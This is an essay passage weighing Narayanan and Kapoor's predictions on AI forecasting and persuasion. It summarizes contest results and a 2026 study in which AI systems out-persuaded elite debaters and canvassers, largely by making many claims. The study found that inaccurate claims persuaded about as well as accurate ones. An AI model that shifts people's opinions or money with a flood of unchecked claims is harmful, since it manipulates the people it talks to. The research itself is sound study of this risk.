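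AI forecasts over several years are mostly untested, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check them. The Metaculus tournaments cover a few months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that most of the ForecastBench questions resolved so far were short-range. A forecaster at Mantic, a British company that builds AI forecasters, believes human judgement still has an edge over periods of years.

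The usual forecasting methods have also led both people and machines to repeatedly underestimate progress in AI. In mid-2026, top human and machine forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. This shared error shows that people and machines can agree even when their forecasts are much less accurate than they could be.

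### The forecasting prediction so far

The forecasting prediction, as worded, has held. No contest has shown AI meaningfully outperforming trained people who work in teams, and the contest closest to that condition, between the ten Pros and the ten bots, ended almost level. These contests are only an approximate test because they covered business, science and sport as well as geopolitics.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction, that people are already close to the irreducible error, is less secure. If they are right, bots should catch up with the best people and then stay level with them. But bots that will go on to surpass people would also be level with them for a time. The bots' score improved by about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the following spring, and by only one point after that, but the record is too short to show whether progress has stopped or only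 paused.

The allowance for "simple automated tools" makes the claim harder to test. Top human forecasters already use AI for research, and if that counts as a simple tool, the human team includes the AI it competes against and could lose only by using it badly. A fairer test would limit people to tools such as a spreadsheet or a program that averages their forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how large a lead would be meaningful. On the 70% events, where skill can gain only 0.04, a lead of 0.01 is a quarter of the possible gain. An insurer or trader could earn a lot from a lead that size over thousands of decisions, but a government deciding once whether to prepare for a war might not notice it.

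### Four experiments on persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than forecasting because researchers can have machines and people try to change the same opinions and compare the results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which AI and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations.

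In the first experiment, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The researchers instructed the persuading systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, to rely on information.

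The human opponents ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters. Before the first experiment, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to take part. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The third experiment used canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

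| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points above the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best was 4.0 points below the AI average. Among people who had opposed a proposal beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

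### Coaching the experts and slowing the machine

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement of about one point could have been due to chance. The gap between them and the AI systems in the same experiment narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1.

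The AI systems normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the systems to roughly human speed and length, making them wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, their lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The AI's advantage in persuasion came mainly from the number of claims it made. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across the 13 conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

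At human speed, the AI seems to have argued about as well as a coached expert. It had slightly more chances to argue, averaging 6.4 exchanges per conversation to the debaters' 4.7. But the researchers had chosen its strategy because it worked well in messages of normal length, and another might work better in short ones.

Adding more claims probably can't raise the effect much further. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, raised it by about 4 points. If each further tripling added the same amount, as the study's roughly logarithmic pattern suggests, another 4 points would take about 110 claims. At the same number of words per claim, that is nearly 6,000 words in 14 minutes, which is faster than most people read, and they also have to reply. A much more persuasive system would therefore need better arguments, more time or repeated conversations.

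### Money for a charity, and what lasted

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave gave more.

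In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies they had discussed five to ten months earlier. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

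The volunteers were paid to read and respond, and the persuaders were strangers, so the results may not carry over to people who can walk away, to conversations by voice, or to a doctor or friend whom the listener already trusts. The study also disabled copying and pasting, so people could not use prepared answers, a simple tool that might have narrowed the gap.

### The prediction about self-interest

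People lose nothing by changing an opinion about UK policy, and they lose very little by giving away a £1 bonus, which also helps others. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same objection to an earlier test with a £20 bonus in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and questioned whether we can learn anything about safety from tests so far removed from real situations. By that standard, the prediction about persuading people against their own interests remains untested. A closer test would give people a larger sum and have the persuader try to talk them into giving it up when no good cause would benefit.

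Even so, the experiments count heavily against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor believed that people were near the limit in persuasion and that human slowness was irrelevant to most tasks. In typed conversation, the AI shifted opinions by about 50% more than elite debaters did, because it was faster. The prediction was about results rather than abilities, and a campaign that sends AI systems to argue with voters gets the larger effect whether it comes from speed or insight. Someone could still reasonably argue that an AI with no more insight than a debater does not resemble the superintelligence people fear.
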